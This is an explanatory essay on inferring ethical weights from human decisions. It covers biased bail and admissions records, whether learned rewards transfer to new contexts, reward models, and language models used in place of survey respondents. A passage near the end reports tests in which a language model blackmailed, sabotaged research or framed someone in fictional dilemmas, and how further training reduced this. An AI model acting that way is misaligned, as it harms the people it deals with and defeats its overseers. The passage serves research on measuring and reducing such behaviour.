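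Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied this test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases in New York between November 2008 and November 2013. Together, these judges heard 243,118 cases. Rambachan and Ludwig used other judges' cases to train a program that predicted each defendant's risk of missing court, and divided defendants into ten risk levels. They then looked for contradictions like the one above among defendants who were alike in the facts that might affect a judge's values.

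| Facts that may affect a judge's values | Judges who failed the test |
| --- | --- |
| None | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% |

These figures account for the fact that some judges would fail by chance when 25 are tested. Without that correction, about half failed. Fewer judges should fail when more facts are allowed to affect their values, but the percentages don't drop steadily, probably because Rambachan and Ludwig regrouped the defendants for each version.

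The judges who failed generally reacted too little to differences in risk. The clearest contradictions all involved defendants with very low or very high predicted risk, and most involved Black defendants. No judge failed when the test covered only the middle of the range of predicted risk.

The assumption about values is still open to challenge. Suppose a judge learns in court that a defendant is caring for small children alone. The defendant may be more likely to miss a court date, but jail would also do more harm than usual. If the judge releases such people and the data don't record the children, the test could wrongly classify her compassion as a failure to recognise risk. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge that unrecorded family circumstances could invalidate their conclusions. They also note that New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019, so the results may not describe judges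 today.

Passing the test doesn't show that a judge's values are acceptable. Three of the test's four versions allow those values to depend on race, so a judge who predicted every risk correctly but consistently demanded stronger reasons to release Black defendants could pass.

### How much of the racial gap is discrimination

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) measured how differently judges treat white and Black defendants who pose the same risk. They used 595,186 New York cases heard by 268 judges. Among cases from the same court and period, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants.

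Such a gap can arise even if a judge treats equally risky people alike. Suppose that, for both races, she releases 90% of the people who would behave well and 50% of those who would miss court or be arrested again. If a larger share of Black defendants is in the second group, she will release a smaller share of them overall.

| Per 100 defendants | White | Black |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would behave well if released | 80 | 70 |
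| Of these, released | 72 | 63 |
| Would miss court or be arrested again | 20 | 30 |
| Of these, released | 10 | 15 |
| Total released | 82 | 78 |

To find out whether this accounts for the real gap, researchers have to know how many people of each race would have misbehaved if judges had released everyone. They could estimate this from the cases of a judge who released nearly everyone. New York had no such judge, so Arnold and colleagues extrapolated from the most lenient judges, using how misconduct changed as judges released more people. They then used these totals to calculate how often each judge released defendants of each race who would have behaved the same way.

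By the most conservative estimate, 4.2 of the 6.8 points, or 62%, reflected different treatment of people with the same potential for misconduct. About 87% of judges treated equally risky defendants differently by race. The extrapolation is the weakest step, but other ways of doing it led to similar conclusions.

A more familiar method is to compare defendants with the same charges and criminal records, but this can hide discrimination. If the police search Black people more often, they will find more offences, and Black defendants will have longer records than equally dangerous white defendants. A judge who relies on those records will then detain Black defendants more often, even if she never considers race. When Arnold and colleagues compared only people with the same record, their estimate of 4.2 points fell by 0.7.

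They also found evidence of two causes of the difference. One is *statistical discrimination*, in which a judge uses race as a clue to a person's risk, and the clue is accurate on average. The other is what economists call *racial bias*, which covers both hostility and false stereotypes, so we can't tell from a finding of racial bias whether to correct the judge's weights or her beliefs.

Statistical discrimination doesn't count as either a mistake or prejudice, because a judge who engages in it may have no false beliefs about racial groups and no hostility towards them. But US law doesn't allow judges to treat defendants worse because of their race, even when race helps predict risk. The objection is ethical, so better predictions wouldn't remove the objection.

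### Removing race and sex from the data

Deleting protected attributes, such as race and sex, before fitting a model is the most obvious remedy for a prejudiced record, but it can fail because other features may serve as *proxies*, carrying information about an attribute that isn't recorded. At St George's, race was never on the form, but surname and place of birth served as proxies for it. Deleting those two would have helped, but many other features can also act as proxies.

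Suppose selectors take 10 points off the score of every applicant with a non-European name, and don't care which school an applicant went to. At one school, 80% of applicants have such names, compared with 10% elsewhere. If the program is given applicants' schools but not their names, the best it can do is apply the average penalty at each school, taking 8 points off everyone from the first school and 1 point off everyone else. The prejudice about names has become a 7-point penalty for attending the first school, and it now also affects applicants there with European names.

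Keeping names in the data while estimating the weights would work better. The program could then attribute the full 10 points to the name and nothing to the school, and the designer could remove the name penalty before anyone used the program. This works only if the model describes the prejudice correctly. If selectors also discounted hospital work when a minority applicant listed it, removing the name penalty would leave part of the discrimination in place.

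Hiding race also makes discrimination harder to detect. The Commission recommended adding a question about racial origin to the national application form, because the share of minority students in a school is hard to interpret without knowing their share among applicants. *A Blot on the Profession* calls it ironic that protecting minorities requires identifying them.

### Learning from outcomes

Another remedy is to learn from the results of the decisions instead of imitating the decisions themselves. A medical school could predict which applicants will become good doctors, and a court could predict who will miss a hearing. This would correct many false beliefs, including some of the judges' mistakes about risk.

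However, records of outcomes depend on earlier decisions. If St George's had rejected nearly all applicants of a certain kind, it would have had almost no evidence of how they would have done. A biased selector who is randomly inconsistent will sometimes admit someone she would usually reject, and the program can learn from that person's results. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* presents a model in which less of this randomness is needed to correct a larger bias. But completely eliminating a bias takes extreme conditions, so a program trained this way is more likely to just reduce it.

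The outcomes may also be biased. An arrest depends on where the police are as well as on what a person does, and the staff who were prejudiced at admission may also give the student's marks. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) studied an algorithm that predicted misconduct from New York data. Although the algorithm learned from outcomes and didn't use race, it recommended releasing white defendants about 8 percentage points more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

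The link between a person's history and their risk can also change. In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (2023), Montana, Nagin and colleagues found that the same risk factors predicted later arrest differently for people born in different years. A program trained on an older generation can therefore be systematically wrong about a younger one.

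Even perfect predictions wouldn't determine what to do. If we knew that a defendant had a 20% risk of missing court, we would still have to decide whether that justifies jail. *Judging facts, judging norms* reports that people who label training data answer differently when asked whether certain facts are present than when asked whether someone has broken a rule that depends on those facts, so factual labels can't simply replace ethical judgements.

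Rambachan compared judges in New York with a statistical rule, and the results depended on how bad it is to jail someone unnecessarily relative to releasing someone who then misses court. Using the rule only for the very low-risk and very high-risk cases where judges made systematic mistakes never did worse than the judges, and did up to 20% better. Replacing the judges in every case did up to 25% worse for some weightings of the two errors. These are cautious estimates because we don't know whether jailed defendants would have missed court, and the figures compare the worst results consistent with that missing data.

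The safest approach is probably to estimate the facts from outcomes and the weights from choices. In the earlier example, outcomes would show that the true risk was 0.2, and the judge's estimates would show that she believed it was 0.4. Her decisions, combined with that belief, would give a safety weight of 0.71, which software could then apply to accurate risks. The method requires a record of what decision-makers believed at the time, which courts and admissions offices rarely keep.

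### Correcting the weights

If the weights themselves reflect prejudice, accurate facts aren't enough. One option is to show people the pattern in their decisions and ask whether they stand by it. A selector who had never noticed that she marked women down might be appalled and want a program that ignored sex. Her considered view would then replace the weight inferred from her past decisions.

Reflection can fail, as it did at St George's, where the senior committee had a chance to reflect on the program and approved it. Collier says that the school quickly suppressed worries about the program, and that many colleagues ostracised him after he reported the discrimination. People who share a prejudice have difficulty noticing it in each other. Reflection is more likely to work if the people affected by the decisions take part, and if the reviewers see concrete comparisons, such as the scores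 of 19 and 37.

A designer can set the weight on race to zero because discrimination is illegal, whatever the record suggests and whether or not the selectors agree. Rambachan notes that researchers may also base their assumptions about a judge's values on what the law or social norms allow her to consider. A decision then fails the test if it makes sense only when the judge gives weight to a forbidden fact. Because this tests decisions against the values a judge is entitled to hold, which may differ from the values she does hold, researchers should state which of the two they have studied.

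Setting one weight to zero doesn't deal with proxies, a problem that US law recognises. In 1971, the Supreme Court ruled against the Duke Power Company, which had required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement applied to everyone, but it excluded most Black employees and had little to do with job performance. As Arnold and colleagues explain, the company's motives didn't matter. A designer could apply the same standard to learned weights by asking whether each feature that disadvantages a group serves the purpose of the decision, and whether another feature would serve it with less harm.

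The law is an incomplete guide. It covers some prejudices and not others, differs between countries, and has at times required discrimination. It also does not settle most choices between values such as honesty and kindness.

### Choosing whose decisions to learn from

A designer could instead leave out the prejudiced decision-makers and learn from the rest, but it is difficult to tell them apart. At St George's, 12% of students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. A designer looking for a fair London medical school to imitate might well have chosen St George's, despite the prejudice in its admissions decisions.

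Experience isn't a reliable sign of fairness either. In New York, Arnold and colleagues found more unequal treatment among longer-serving judges than among newly appointed ones. It was also greater among stricter judges and those who saw fewer Black defendants. Averaging many people's decisions wouldn't solve the problem, since most of the judges erred in the same direction.

If researchers can measure unequal treatment directly, they can use that measure to correct decisions rather than guess whom to trust. Arnold and colleagues simulated a policy that set separate release rates for white and Black defendants so that people with the same potential for misconduct had the same chance of release. Applying the policy to the most discriminatory judges reduced average unequal treatment by 36%, and applying it to all judges nearly eliminated unequal treatment. The policy corrects decisions but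 doesn't reveal what weights an unprejudiced judge would have used.

### Whose values the corrections contain

Whoever decides which parts of a record are prejudice has values too, so critics can object that a "corrected" model has only replaced the selectors' ethics with the designer's. For example, Richards and McManus, who worked at another London medical school, discussed the seemingly neutral option of choosing applicants by exam results alone in a 1987 letter to the British Medical Journal. They argued that society would have to accept that schools would admit some candidates whom they currently considered less suitable, and would stop judging personal qualities, which many applicants think a fair process should include.

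The bail studies involve similar choices. Arnold and colleagues count 4.2 points of the 6.8-point racial gap as unequal treatment, because they compare people with the same potential for misconduct. They take that potential as given, although they recognise that policing, housing and discrimination at work may have affected it. Someone who thinks that courts should compensate for those injustices might want to close the whole gap. In the simulations, quotas based on the raw gap led to slightly unequal treatment of white defendants by Arnold and colleagues' measure. Whether that is an overcorrection depends on which idea of fairness is right, a question that can't be answered from the data.

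Every correction to the record of past decisions involves someone's values, but so does leaving the record alone, because that defers entirely to whoever made the decisions. At St George's, this meant applying the selectors' preferences to thousands of applicants who had no say in them. Since every option involves someone's values, that alone isn't a reason to reject a correction.

Some corrections depend much less on the designer's values than others. Correcting a judge's false belief about a defendant's risk leaves her weights in place, and she would probably welcome it if she wants to jail only dangerous people. Removing a racial penalty that she would defend overrides her, so it needs a justification that doesn't depend on her approval, such as the law or the claims of the people she harms. Designers can make these corrections easier to challenge by publishing the original weights next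 to the corrected ones, with the reason for each change. They can also report how the results vary with disputed assumptions, as Rambachan and Ludwig did when they gave four estimates of how many judges make mistakes.

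## Testing whether the weights hold in new situations

Weights that describe a person accurately and fairly in the recorded situations can still be wrong in others. Learned weights *transfer* if they stay accurate in contexts absent from the data. Researchers usually test a model by setting aside some choices at random and checking how well the model predicts them. Those choices come from the same contexts as the rest, so a model can predict them well and still fail in a new context.

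### Values that always agree in the record

Suppose a nurse chose between two replies hundreds of times, and one of them was always better by 0.3 on both honesty and kindness. One observer gives honesty a weight of 0.8 and kindness 0.2, and another observer swaps the two. Under a logistic choice model with a sharpness of 5, both observers predict that the nurse picks the better reply 82% of the time, so these choices can't show whose weights are right. Then a new case comes up in which one reply gains 0.5 in honesty and loses 0.5 in kindness. The first observer predicts an 82% chance that the nurse picks that reply, and the second predicts 18%.

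| Weights on honesty and kindness | Lead of the better reply in the record | Predicted choices of it | Lead of the more honest reply in the new case | Predicted choices of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.30 | 82% | 0.30 | 82% |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.30 | 82% | −0.30 | 18% |

Both sets of weights fit the recorded choices equally well but favour opposite replies in the new case, and hundreds more choices like the old ones wouldn't help distinguish between them.

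Unequal leads help only a little in telling the two sets of weights apart. If the better reply were always ahead by 0.4 on honesty and 0.2 on kindness, the first weights would predict that she chooses it 86% of the time, and the second weights 77%. But an observer who doesn't know her sharpness could raise the assumed value to 7.5 and get 86% from the second weights too. Records of ratings may often have this problem, because a careful reply tends to be both truer and kinder than a careless one.

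The same thing happens in the video game CoinRun, where the coin that the player has to collect is always on the right. As *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) explains, a program trained on the game can mistake running to the right for the goal. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that irrelevant features, noisy answers and facts hidden from the program all made such confusion worse when programs learned from people's preferences.

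When several values could explain the same examples, earlier training can determine which one a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained language models on documents about how a model should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models fine-tuned on identical examples could end up with different values if the documents had been different.

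### Contexts, stakes and rules outside the record

A law-abiding citizen probably wouldn't smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger, but might do it for their own child. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) uses this example to show how much a relationship can matter. If every recorded choice concerned strangers, the model couldn't learn the effect of kinship, even if kinship were added to its list of features, because kinship would never vary in the data.

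A new situation can also have higher stakes than any recorded decision. Suppose an employee gives loyalty a weight of 0.6 and honesty 0.4, and sometimes covers for colleagues who come in late. Each lie scores +0.1 on loyalty and -0.1 on honesty, and she covers for them about 52% of the time. If a colleague then falsifies a safety test, both scores might be ten times as large. The weighted sum also grows tenfold, and the model predicts that she'll cover for this colleague 73% of the time. But many people who tell small lies for a friend would refuse to tell a big one.

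Past choices may also reflect rules that no longer apply. People adapt to the rules they live under, so a pattern observed under one policy may disappear when the policy changes. The economist Robert Lucas made this point about economic policy in 1976, and economists call it the Lucas critique.

For example, suppose nurses give honesty a weight of 0.6 and their own job security 0.4. At a hospital that punishes mistakes, reporting one gains 0.5 in honesty and loses 1 in security. The weighted total is −0.10, so the nurses report about 38% of their mistakes. If the hospital stops punishing mistakes, the total rises to 0.30 and they report about 82%. A program that copied the old reporting rate would still predict 38%.

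Economists deal with this by estimating preferences and then working out what people would do under the new rules, as in the study of Danish car taxes. The method works for the nurses only if the model includes job security and the weights don't depend on the rules. But years of punishment may have taught some nurses to hide mistakes even when it is safe to report them.

The new decisions may also come from different people or a different time. Weights learned from doctors who trained when it was normal to hide a cancer diagnosis would probably be wrong for their younger colleagues. The same person's weights may also change over time.

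### Systems that change the choices people face

A system can make its learned weights out of date by acting on them. Chen, Williams and colleagues studied this in *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, using a hypothetical epidemic with a scarce cure. Each of 33 online participants answered 20 questions about which of two plans was morally better. The plans gave the cure to different groups over several phases, and participants could see how many people in each group would be cured or die.

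The model lets a group's priority end once enough of its members have the cure:

R = Σ wᵢ · min(xᵢ, cᵢ)

Here, xᵢ is the share of group i that has received the cure, wᵢ is the group's weight, and cᵢ is the share that the participant considers enough. Suppose a participant gives caregivers a weight of 0.5 up to a share of 40%, and the elderly a weight of 0.3 up to 80%. Curing another tenth of the caregivers is worth 0.05 at first, while curing another tenth of the elderly is worth 0.03. Once 40% of caregivers have the cure, curing more of them is worth nothing, so the elderly come first. A program that learned its priorities in the first month and never updated them would keep favouring caregivers.

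On average, participants did put caregivers first when few people had the cure. Later, the elderly and people who had followed public health advice became more important. This is only suggestive, since the sample was too small to test for statistical significance. Also, under the formula, each group's priority can only fall as more of its members are cured. The participants' written reasons, which are better evidence, generally agreed with the priorities the program inferred.

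Chen and colleagues also describe a real case at Memorial Medical Center, a New Orleans hospital wrecked by a storm. The staff couldn't evacuate everyone, and over several days they changed from putting the most vulnerable patients first to trying to do the most good overall. A record of their decisions on the first day would have been a poor guide to their decisions on the last day.

### When a learned reward survives a changed environment

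Theorems in inverse reinforcement learning address one kind of change, in which a person's aims stay the same but their actions have different consequences. Suppose a doctor explains every diagnosis in person, and her patients then understand it. We can't tell from this whether she values the explaining or the understanding. At another hospital, many patients don't speak her language. A program that learned to value explaining would keep explaining as before, while one that learned to value understanding would fetch an interpreter.

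Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this problem to a known result about rewards. The best behaviour in an environment stays the same if we change the reward r to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where an action a leads from state s to state s′, Φ can be any function of the state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The added terms work like a loan. The person receives points for reaching a state and repays them on leaving it, so no course of action becomes more attractive than before.

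A program that learns values from a doctor's decisions can fail in a new situation if it values an action for itself when the doctor values it only for its result. Suppose that at one hospital, patients understand what the doctor explains to them. The program can then match the doctor's behaviour by giving points for explaining rather than for understanding. At a second hospital, where patients don't understand the explanations, it still gives points for explaining.

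Fu and colleagues prove that a learned reward survives any change in consequences under these conditions:

- The person's true reward depends only on the state they are in, and not on the action that led there.
- The learned reward has the same restriction, and it reproduces the person's behaviour in the original environment.
- A chain of states links every state to every other, and for each pair of neighbours in the chain there is some state that could lead to either of them in one step.

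The learned reward then differs from the true one only by a constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. The proof assumes that the person chooses with the same kind of randomness as in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

The condition about links matters because some rewards never affect a choice. Suppose the doctor's schedule always alternates between visiting a patient and visiting a family. Adding ten points to every patient visit wouldn't change her behaviour, because she can't change how many she makes. If she later had to choose between the two kinds of visit, those ten points could determine which she chose.

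The first condition is the hardest to accept for ethics. It fails for someone who objects to lying itself, even when the lie leaves everyone as well informed and happy as the truth would. A designer can add "has lied" to the state, as with the doctor's promise earlier, but only after realising that it matters.

In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal in a maze after the researchers moved a wall. Only the agent whose reward depended solely on the state reached the goal consistently. Agents whose rewards also depended on actions kept taking the old path, which was now blocked.

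In another test, a four-legged robot learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its front legs. With the state-only reward, the altered robot learned to crawl on its hind legs and scored 130, compared with 316 for a robot trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the original robot scored −59 and didn't move forward.

On a standard running task with no changes to the robot, the state-only reward scored 1,089 points, below both copying (1,359) and a less restricted reward (1,239). Anyone who compared the methods only in the original conditions would have rejected the state-only reward, even though it was the one that transferred.

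### Learning from two different environments

The theorem assumes perfect knowledge of how the person behaves, but real records are finite. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how much the limited data matters when the reward may depend on actions. Earlier researchers had proved that perfect knowledge of behaviour in two environments can determine the reward, even if the two differ only slightly.

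In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's counterexample, the person's actions have no effect in one environment and almost none in the other. For example, a nurse might work at two hospitals where patients nearly always learn their diagnosis from someone else, whatever she does. She would behave almost the same way whether she wanted them to know it or wanted to keep it from them. A program could therefore learn the opposite of her aim, fit the records of her behavior at both hospitals almost perfectly, and do great harm at a third hospital where the nurse's actions determine whether patients find out.

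Their main result says how different the environments have to be:

error in a new environment ≤ fitting error / (k · sin²(θ/2))

The angle θ measures how differently the two environments respond to a person's actions, and k depends on the details of the problem. When θ is 90 degrees, sin²(θ/2) is 0.5. When θ is 10 degrees, it is about 0.0076, so the fit has to be about 66 times as accurate for the same guarantee. If the record comes from only one environment, the guarantee covers only environments similar to it.

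In one test, simulated people crossed a grid, some in a north wind and some in an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments differ more, and the reward learned from both groups then worked better in a south wind. For learning ethical weights, a record of one doctor's decisions at two very different hospitals may therefore be more useful than a longer record from only one of them.

These are worst-case guarantees, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the guarantees often require an extremely accurate fit. The theorems also apply only if the person has the same reward everywhere. They cover a doctor who moves to a hospital with different procedures, but not one who cares less about honesty when the patient is her mother.

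### Testing on whole contexts

Since no theorem covers weights that change with context, researchers have to test them. A reasonable procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the record by context. Leave out one context completely, estimate the weights from the others, and predict the choices in the missing one. Repeat this for each context.
2. Add cases to every context in which the values conflict. Without them, both sets of weights in the nurse example would pass.
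3. Make the same predictions with a model that ignores context, and with weights estimated from other choices in the missing context. The first comparison shows whether modelling context helps at all, and the second shows how much accuracy is lost by not having data from that context.
4. Report the error for each missing context and the range of errors, as well as the average.

The comparison in step 3 can show that a test was too easy. In the earlier example with three known contexts, the formula predicted an honesty weight of 0.62 for the missing context, in which the listener is ill and has a decision to make. With that weight, the person would choose the frank reply over the gentle one about 65% of the time. A model that ignores context and uses the average rate across the three known contexts predicts 63%. If the person turned out to be frank 64% of the time, both predictions would be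 off by about one percentage point, and we would have learned almost nothing about the formula. The researchers would need a context in which the two predictions differ more.

A model that ignores context also depends on how common each context was in the record. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that such a model effectively ranks options by a *Borda count*, in which an option gets a point for every other option it beats. Suppose that at work, someone prefers a frank reply to a gentle one and a gentle one to an evasive one, but at a sickbed, they prefer gentle to evasive and evasive to frank.

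| Share of conversations at work | Frank | Gentle | Evasive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 110 | 145 | 45 |
| 80% | 160 | 120 | 20 |

The table gives the points per 100 conversations, assuming each pair of replies comes up equally often. The gentle reply wins in the first record and the frank one in the second, although the person's preferences in each context are the same in both records. The winner changes when two-thirds of the conversations are at work. A model fitted to one mix of contexts can therefore fail on another, even if both contexts were in the data.

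Leaving out individual cases is a weaker test than leaving out contexts. For instance, Morlat and colleagues' program learns the contexts for each act from people's judgements of scenarios about that act. If it correctly predicted the judgement of one more scenario about the same act, we still wouldn't know how well it would do on an act it wasn't trained on.

Researchers can also test the estimation method on simulated people whose weights they know. Nowak did this for a model of who should get humanitarian aid first. He generated 104 million responses from a simulated population, hid the true weights from the program, and checked whether it recovered them. It passed all 16 checks, although he says two were weaker than their titles suggest.

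This test is useful for finding errors in the method, but it can't show whether real people's weights transfer. It should also use a realistic amount of data. Nowak cites a rule of thumb of 50 observations per weight in a neural network. The network that corrects his model's basic predictions has 2,353 weights, so it would need about 118,000 observations. The planned study will collect only several thousand comparisons per group.

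### How much uncertainty to report

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) provides a method for estimating a model's error on a new group of people. The method is to fit the model to some groups, test it on others, and repeat this with different divisions of the groups. The spread of the resulting errors gives a range that should contain the new group's error with a known probability.

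In predicting how much money people would accept in place of a gamble, two flexible machine-learning methods slightly outperformed economic formulas when the training and test data came from the same group. The formulas were more reliable when the data came from different groups. An error of 1 means that a method predicted about as well as the best method fitted to the new group itself. The range with an 81% chance of containing the error for a new group was 1.02 to 2.62 for a standard economic formula and 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, a machine-learning method.

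The difference almost disappeared when every group had faced the same gambles. So the flexible methods seem to have had more trouble with unfamiliar gambles than with unfamiliar people. This is encouraging for simple weighted sums, which resemble the economic formulas, but gambles are a narrow test. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) cautions that more evidence is needed on how widely the finding applies.

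The basic method assumes that the new group comes from the same pool as the old ones. We would learn little about a courtroom from a range calculated from offices, shops and classrooms, unless a courtroom could just as easily have been among the contexts tested. An extended version allows for some difference between the new group and the old ones. The number of contexts also matters more than the number of choices in each, because with three contexts there are only three to leave out, even if each contains a million choices.

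### Tests of reward models

AI companies train language models using *reward models*, which score possible replies. Developers usually use the two-option formula to fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of replies.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one set of preferences and tested them on others. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, which differed in their questions, writing styles and annotators. In each case, a small model learned from the original choices and then labelled new pairs to train a larger model. They tested how far the larger model would surpass the small one.

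The results on the original dataset did not predict the results on the others well. In one harmlessness test, the larger model beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on its original dataset and by 0.52 on another. Differences that small could be noise, but SEAM produced much larger ones. In this method, the large model writes reasons based on principles before the small one chooses a label. Trained on one helpfulness dataset, SEAM did 15.67 points worse than its teacher on that dataset but 9.95 and 6.25 points better on the other two.

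Le and colleagues got a better balance by keeping the larger model's internal representations close to what they were before training. This method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. It still failed in some cases, including one where the larger model did better than its teacher on the original dataset but 2.61 points worse on another. The datasets differ in so many ways that we can't tell which difference caused the failure.

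*RMGAP* (2026) takes four replies in different styles and writes a question to suit each one, so the replies stay the same but the best one changes with the question. Five reward models picked the better of two replies 63–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test covers preferences about style, and ethical preferences may be harder to follow from one context to another.

### Training language models on cases, reasons and advice

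A language model's success on familiar cases can also be misleading. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model did one of these things 22% of the time. They then compared several kinds of further training.

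| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also discusses its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The AI always behaved well in both of the 30-million-token datasets, which differed mainly in how much it said about its reasons. This resembles the nurse's record, where the same choices fit two sets of weights, and knowing the nurse's reasons could have helped us decide which to believe. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers, but they don't fully understand why it works.

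In the advice data, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only had to talk about it. The data therefore had little in common with the test, which makes the success of training on it better evidence of transfer. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated audit, while training on dilemmas similar to the test improved the test score but not the audit results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in very different situations, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them.

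The results depended on the quality of the advice, so they don't show that every kind of ethical advice would work. Claude had rewritten each reply to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without that step the rate was 19%. The tests also cover a limited set of situations, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in others.

### Using language models in place of people

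If the recorded decisions don't cover a context, researchers could ask a language model what people would do in it. This would be far cheaper than a new survey, but it works only if the model's judgements change with context as people's do.

Sauter and Schirmer tested this with 22 language models and 132 people. They wrote three new versions of dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule. One spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the suffering vividly, and the third replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member.

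People were 12 percentage points more likely to favour breaking the rule when it would help someone close to them. The vivid description raised that likelihood by 10 points and the benefits by 8. For most of the models, the benefits had the largest effect. A researcher who used these models to fill in missing data about families would probably underestimate how much a relationship matters compared with the consequences.

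Models that agreed with people more often on the original dilemmas didn't always match the changes in people's answers better. GPT-4o mini matched people on 65% of the originals and OpenHermes, a small open model, on 35%. Yet for two of the three versions, the changes in OpenHermes's answers were closer to people's than GPT-4o mini's were. This comparison is rough, because it covers 20 dilemmas and each person saw only one version of each. If the versions were evenly divided, about 33 people judged each one. The sampling error in each human change could then be about 12 points, as large as the average change.

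Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas from an online forum. For each dilemma, they measured the difference between the share of people who judged the behaviour acceptable and the share of a model's answers that called it acceptable. The models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, the average difference was about 34 percentage points for the GPT models and 30 for a group of different models combined. Even the best models often gave mostly one answer.

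A model standing in for people would distort the estimated weights if it chose the more popular reply more often than they do. If 60% of people chose the frank reply, the product of sharpness and the gap between the replies would be about 0.4. If the model chose it 95% of the time, the product would be about 2.9, and people would seem about seven times as decisive as they are.

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 82% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for people's ten most common. Russo and colleagues improved the match by telling models which values people tend to mention on each topic, but this requires human data. The models they tested are now old, so newer ones may do better.

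A model's answers also depend on the role it is given. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measured how much of one outcome models would trade for another. Changing the deployment context changed these exchange rates by a median factor of 2.47. For example, a change of that size could take a model from valuing honesty twice as much as kindness to valuing it about five times as much. Leaving out the context doesn't solve this, because the supposedly neutral version was often an outlier.

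Language models are probably most useful for suggesting features that might matter and for writing new dilemmas. Before using a language model's answers as data, researchers should ask people about at least some of the contexts missing from the human data and check whether the model predicts how people's choices change. These checks should include dilemmas people disagree about, because a model can do well on the others by learning what almost everyone agrees on.

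## Deciding when to act on the weights and when to ask

Even well-tested weights will sometimes give the wrong answer, so a program that acts for someone has to decide when to go ahead and when to ask first. Acting risks a mistake, and asking takes up the person's time. Privacy permissions, such as whether a phone app may see its owner's location, are a useful example because researchers have built programs that predict people's decisions and act on the predictions. These programs usually predict "allow" or "refuse" directly instead of estimating a weight for privacy, but the problem of when to ask is the same.

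### Why one answer isn't enough

In Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, the norms of a context determine whether a flow of information is right or wrong. A patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a flow by five things: the type of data, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the purpose or conditions of sharing. Changing any of them can make an acceptable flow unacceptable.

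In the 2010s, Android and iOS adopted a policy called *ask on first use*. The first time an app requested a type of data, the phone asked the owner for permission and applied the answer to all of that app's later requests for that data. This policy ignored most of the context. Someone who let a map app use their location to find a restaurant also let it use their location while running unseen in the background.

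### Predicting people's answers

In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) studied 131 people who used modified Android phones for about a month. Roughly once a day, the phone named data an app had just accessed and asked whether the owner would have allowed it. Participants refused in 60% of their 4,224 answers. However, the access had already happened, and the prompt made clear that the answer would have no effect, so participants could refuse without losing anything.

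About half of the participants (53%) allowed nearly everything or refused nearly everything. The rest varied their answers, partly according to whether the app was visible. An ask-on-first-use policy would have had a median accuracy of 93% for the first group and 64% for the second. Asking separately about visible and invisible uses of each app would have taken about 16 questions per person instead of 12, with no gain in accuracy.

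The researchers' program used more of the context. Its features were the type of data, the time of day, whether the requesting app was visible, and how often the person had refused similar requests. Requests counted as similar if they came from the same app, or came while the person was using the same app on screen. Surprisingly, the requesting app's name didn't help. Wijesekera and colleagues suggest that people respond to the role an app is playing. For example, a map app is a navigator while someone is following its directions, but more like an eavesdropper when it runs unseen.

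The program started with what it had learned from the other 130 people and then used each person's answers to 12 first-use questions. Its median accuracy on later answers was 96.8%, whereas refusing everything would have had a median accuracy of 75%. Accuracy was much lower, at about 80%, for people who varied their answers, although the program still made 43% fewer errors for them than ask-on-first-use did.

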